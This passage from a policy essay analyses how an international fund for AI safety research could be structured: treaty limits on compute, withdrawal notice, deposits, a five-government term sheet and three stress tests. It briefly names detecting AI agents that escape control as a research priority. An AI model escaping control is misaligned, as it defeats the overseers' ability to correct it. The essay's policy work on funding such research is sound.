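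The company could still cancel the evaluator's passwords, and the $60 million in the trustee's account would not restore them. The agreement would also need a minimum period of access, perhaps two years, and a duty to announce any new restriction within a week. Curl suggests making companies pay by law instead. If about 45 companies able to build their own large models each paid $200,000 a year for audits, an international organisation would collect about $9 million a year. A legal requirement is more secure than a voluntary deposit, but governments would have to pass the laws.

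### Limiting AI and paying for safety need different terms

Most proposals for international AI agreements would restrict what countries and companies may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains one of the strictest. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement's governing council.

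A country that obeys such a limit while a rival ignores it could fall behind in a technology with military uses, so the terms of exit have to protect the country that complies. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how long it takes to build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts construction. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond at about the time the outsider was ready.

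The figure depends on that scenario. Finke notes that the notice period would have to change if construction became faster. He would omit the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of building such AI. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

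A duty to pay $40 million a year raises none of these problems, because A can pay it and still build as many data centres as it likes. Finke's four months would be too short for the invented fund, because A pays only once a year. Other devices also affect limits and payments differently.

| Device | Limit on AI development | Duty to pay for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | Short enough to answer a rival | Long enough to include at least one payment |
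| Early delivery | Moving chips into monitored buildings | Cash, notes or a deposit |
| Release if another party stops | Often necessary, because complying alone may be dangerous | Harmful, because the remaining money is still useful |
| Amendment | Quick, as limits go out of date | Slow for the sum, quick for its use |
| Fixed end date | Developers may prepare to race when it arrives | Legislatures know the most they will have to pay |

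Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over amendments so that the agreement can respond quickly. That makes sense for a technical threshold, but it would be a poor rule for A's debt, because two governments that both wanted to pay less could release each other from what they owe.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which any training run above a set size would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. A network of national AI institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The proposals the paper reviews set such thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, and most would need regular revision because better methods achieve more with fewer calculations.

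A calendar date is a much better trigger for a payment than a failed safety test. If A had to pay an extra $20 million once anybody built a model that failed a test, A would have a reason to dispute the test. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, so A would often have a respectable argument.

Treaty limits depend on contributions in one respect, since somebody has to pay the inspectors. A government that disliked the treaty could leave its limits formally in place and underfund its own institute. Curl's rule, meant for this situation, is that an international AI organisation's core functions should survive the loss of every voluntary contribution. He argues that such an organisation will have to make decisions that anger powerful members, and that it cannot do so if they can stop its work by withholding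 money. The International Organization for Migration would fail this test, because it took 95 per cent of its 2024 budget from voluntary contributions.

The rule is expensive to follow in full. Curl estimates that enforcing standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year, and joint research between $1 billion and $10 billion, although research on AI risks alone would cost less. If the invented fund's core staff cost $10 million a year, paying them from an endowment that earned 4 per cent would require $250 million, half of what the five governments pledged. A reserve covering two years of these costs would require only $20 million and would give the fund time to find new money or close in an orderly way.

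Curl also supports limits on how much of a programme one donor may fund. Under a 25 per cent limit, A could give the invented fund only $100 million, because the other four governments give $300 million. The fund would depend less on A, but it would turn away $100 million. It would be better to accept A's full $200 million and apply the limit only to work that has to continue if A leaves.

### How far experience with other funds applies

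Like funds for aid, climate and science, shared AI safety efforts depend on a few large contributors, so the lesson from those funds about planning for the loss of the largest one applies directly. The comparison is weaker where contributors compete with each other.

A climate fund's success rarely harms a contributor, but a method that makes AI models more reliable may also make them easier to sell. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and a government with such a short lead may worry about anything that helps the other side. Curl reports that companies similarly fear others would use access to their models to train competing ones.

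Rivalry can destroy the reason for having a fund. In the earlier example, governments X and Y each got $60 million in benefits from every $100 million spent, so each gained $20 million if both paid $100 million. Suppose the results also help the other government's companies, and this costs each government $15 million per $100 million spent. Each government's net benefit per $100 million then falls to $45 million, so when both pay, each receives $90 million and loses $10 million. A penalty for leaving cannot fix this, because both governments would be better off not joining.

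The five governments should therefore choose research that makes everyone safer without giving anyone much of an advantage. Tests for dangerous abilities and ways to detect AI agents that escape control are likely candidates. ITER's members include rivals that share valuable technology, but fusion power is still far from the market, while AI is already being sold.

Chips also age much faster than laboratories or vaccine factories, which is why the compute clauses use standard hours. Research plans may age almost as fast. A five-year programme to study one kind of model could be out of date in its second year, so an AI fund needs more freedom to change its projects than most aid funds do.

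Companies play a larger part here than in most climate funds, and they are often the subject of the research they pay for. OpenAI said its money would not "influence the existing process" for choosing Alignment Project grants, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. An outside body, Renaissance Philanthropy, helped OpenAI administer its grant. These arrangements reduce OpenAI's influence over individual grants, but a fund that hopes for a second gift may still hesitate to support research that embarrasses the donor.

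Unlike a government, a company needs no vote in a legislature, so it can pay its whole pledge on the day it signs. A fund should require it to do so, because the company's priorities may change within months and a later owner may not share them.

### A one-page term sheet

The term sheet below is for an AI safety research fund with the same five governments and the same $500 million. Contributors B, C, D and E have authority to commit their full pledges, but A's legislature votes each year.

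| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Form | All five governments and the trustee sign one agreement, under which each contributor "shall pay" stated sums on stated dates. |
| Authority | Each government obtains approval for its first payment before it signs. A government that needs annual votes uses its best efforts to win each one by the previous 30 September. |
| Payment | At signature in 2027, each contributor pays two instalments: the one for 2027, and the one for 2031 as a deposit. It pays the rest each 31 March from 2028 to 2030 and gives the trustee a promissory note six months before each date. |
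| Trigger | The fund starts when unqualified commitments reach $350m. This condition then lapses, and nobody may pay less because somebody else has left. |
| Exit | A contributor gives 12 months' notice, pays every approved instalment due in that time and forfeits its deposit. The parties foresee that the lead in AI may change hands. |
| Amendment | A cut needs two-thirds of the other contributors' votes, including at least two governments, and the trustee's consent. A simple majority of the board chooses the research. |
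| Enforcement | The trustee publishes a missed payment within a week and charges 8 per cent interest. After 30 days the contributor loses its board vote and early access to results. Disputes go to arbitration. |
| Grants | The fund promises only money it holds. Grants last up to two years, and the fund can end them with 90 days' notice. |
| Results | Researchers publish their findings. The board may delay publication by 90 days for security reasons, but urgent warnings go to everyone at once. |
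| Companies | They pay in cash at signature, have no vote and supply at most 20 per cent of any programme's budget. |
| Trustee | It is independent of all contributors, and the agreement names a successor in case it closes. |

The deposit replaces the earlier draft's exit charge for signed grants, because this fund signs only grants it can already pay for. A pays its last $40 million four years early, which costs it about $6 million at 4 per cent interest. In return, the fund always has a year's money in reserve and can promise researchers two-year grants.

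Only A's first $80 million counts towards the threshold, because the rest still depends on its legislature. The other four's unqualified commitments total $300 million, which is below the threshold. A's $80 million raises the total to $380 million, so the fund can start.

### Three tests

In the first test, A's new government gives notice in January 2028. By then the fund has spent $100 million and was due to spend another $400 million by the end of 2031. A's previous government had already won the vote for the March 2028 instalment and deposited a note for it. In the second test, a company in a country outside the fund suddenly takes the lead. A and B both want to put more money into their own AI industries, and they give notice in the same month.

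| | Leavers keep to the exit terms | Leavers pay nothing more | Plain annual instalments, and leavers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves | $320m left | $280m left | $240m left |
| A and B leave | $280m left | $220m left | $160m left |

If only A leaves and it keeps to the terms, it pays $120 million in total and saves $80 million. If it refuses to honour its note, the fund still keeps the $80 million that A paid at signature. The deposit is therefore worth $40 million to the fund, and the note is worth another $40 million if A's treasury honours it. A would gain little by waiting until April 2028, because it would have paid the same $120 million by then, although its legislature could refuse the 2029 instalment.

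In the second test, A might claim that the rival's lead is a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks a realistic chance that an outside state will overtake the members is one of the likelier ways to meet that article's conditions. This is plausible for a limit on AI development, but the argument is weak for a payment, because the rival's success doesn't change the $40 million a year that A owes. The exit clause weakens the argument further by stating that the parties foresaw such a change.

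Leaving would also do little for A's own AI industry. Curl notes that large technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and A's $40 million would make no visible difference to a race on that scale. A could have a better reason to leave if it feared that the fund's results were helping the rival. The 90-day delay on publication is meant to address that fear.

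In the last test, nobody withdraws, but in January 2029 a new kind of AI model makes much of the fund's research obsolete. The fund has spent $200 million, holds $100 million in deposits and expects another $200 million, so it has $300 million left. If it has promised $60 million of this to research teams over the coming year, ending all those grants with 90 days' notice would cost about $15 million. The board could move the other $285 million to new work by a simple majority. If the fund had signed five-year grants for the whole $500 million in 2027, it would have had very little left to move.

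That flexibility would make researchers' jobs less secure. A university may not hire someone for a post that could end in 90 days, and good scientists may prefer a more secure job at an AI company. The fund could guarantee salaries for a full year and keep the 90-day rule for equipment and compute.

### The case against binding

Critics of binding terms can point out that AI develops faster than governments agree on treaties or budgets. The Alignment Project almost doubled its funding in seven months without any published contribution terms, and OpenAI went from a pledge to signed agreements with evaluators in about nine weeks. Negotiating deposits, arbitration and voting rules among five governments could easily take an extra year.

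The harm from that year's delay can outweigh the benefit of the term sheet. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that A wants to leave after the first year. On average, the fund then receives $420 million with plain instalments, or $460 million under the term sheet if A keeps to the exit terms. But if research loses more than about 9 per cent of its value for each year it is late, $460 million a year from now is worth less than $420 million today. Many people who worry about AI risk would put the loss higher than that.

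The governments could pay their 2027 instalments and deposits under a short agreement within a few months, and negotiate the rest once the fund is running. The fund would then start with $200 million, including $80 million from A. If the negotiations failed, it would still have that money, but the other governments would have no firm promise of more.

A binding agreement can also commit governments to the wrong priorities. Finke observes that governments' views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other areas of policy. Letting the board choose which research to fund addresses part of this problem, as the test with obsolete research shows. It does not help if research turns out to be the wrong response and the money would have done more good elsewhere, for example in defending hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Defining the agreement's purpose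 broadly would allow for some such changes, and the five-year term limits the damage from the rest.

The objection about leading states is the hardest to answer. A country with the best AI companies has the most to contribute but also needs partners least. Curl doubts that such a country would defer to an international body when it and a few allies could set the rules themselves. In September 2026 the American government chose a voluntary accord, which Trump praised as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. Requiring deposits and arbitration might keep the United States out.

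If A refuses to join the hypothetical fund, the fund misses its $350 million threshold and cannot start, so all of the expected $460 million is lost. Insisting on the term sheet is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a refusal by less than about 9 percentage points. If the threshold were $300 million, the other four could start without A and the loss would be $160 million, so the fund could accept an increase of up to 25 percentage points in the chance of a refusal.

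A lower threshold therefore lets the fund ask more of A, but it also lets A stay out and benefit from what the others pay for. Without A, the fund may also lose access to the most advanced models, which the other four cannot replace with money. If A has those models, the governments should probably lower the threshold and be ready to give up the arbitration clause to bring A in, but keep the deposit, because it is the part of the term sheet that still works if A later ignores everything it signed.
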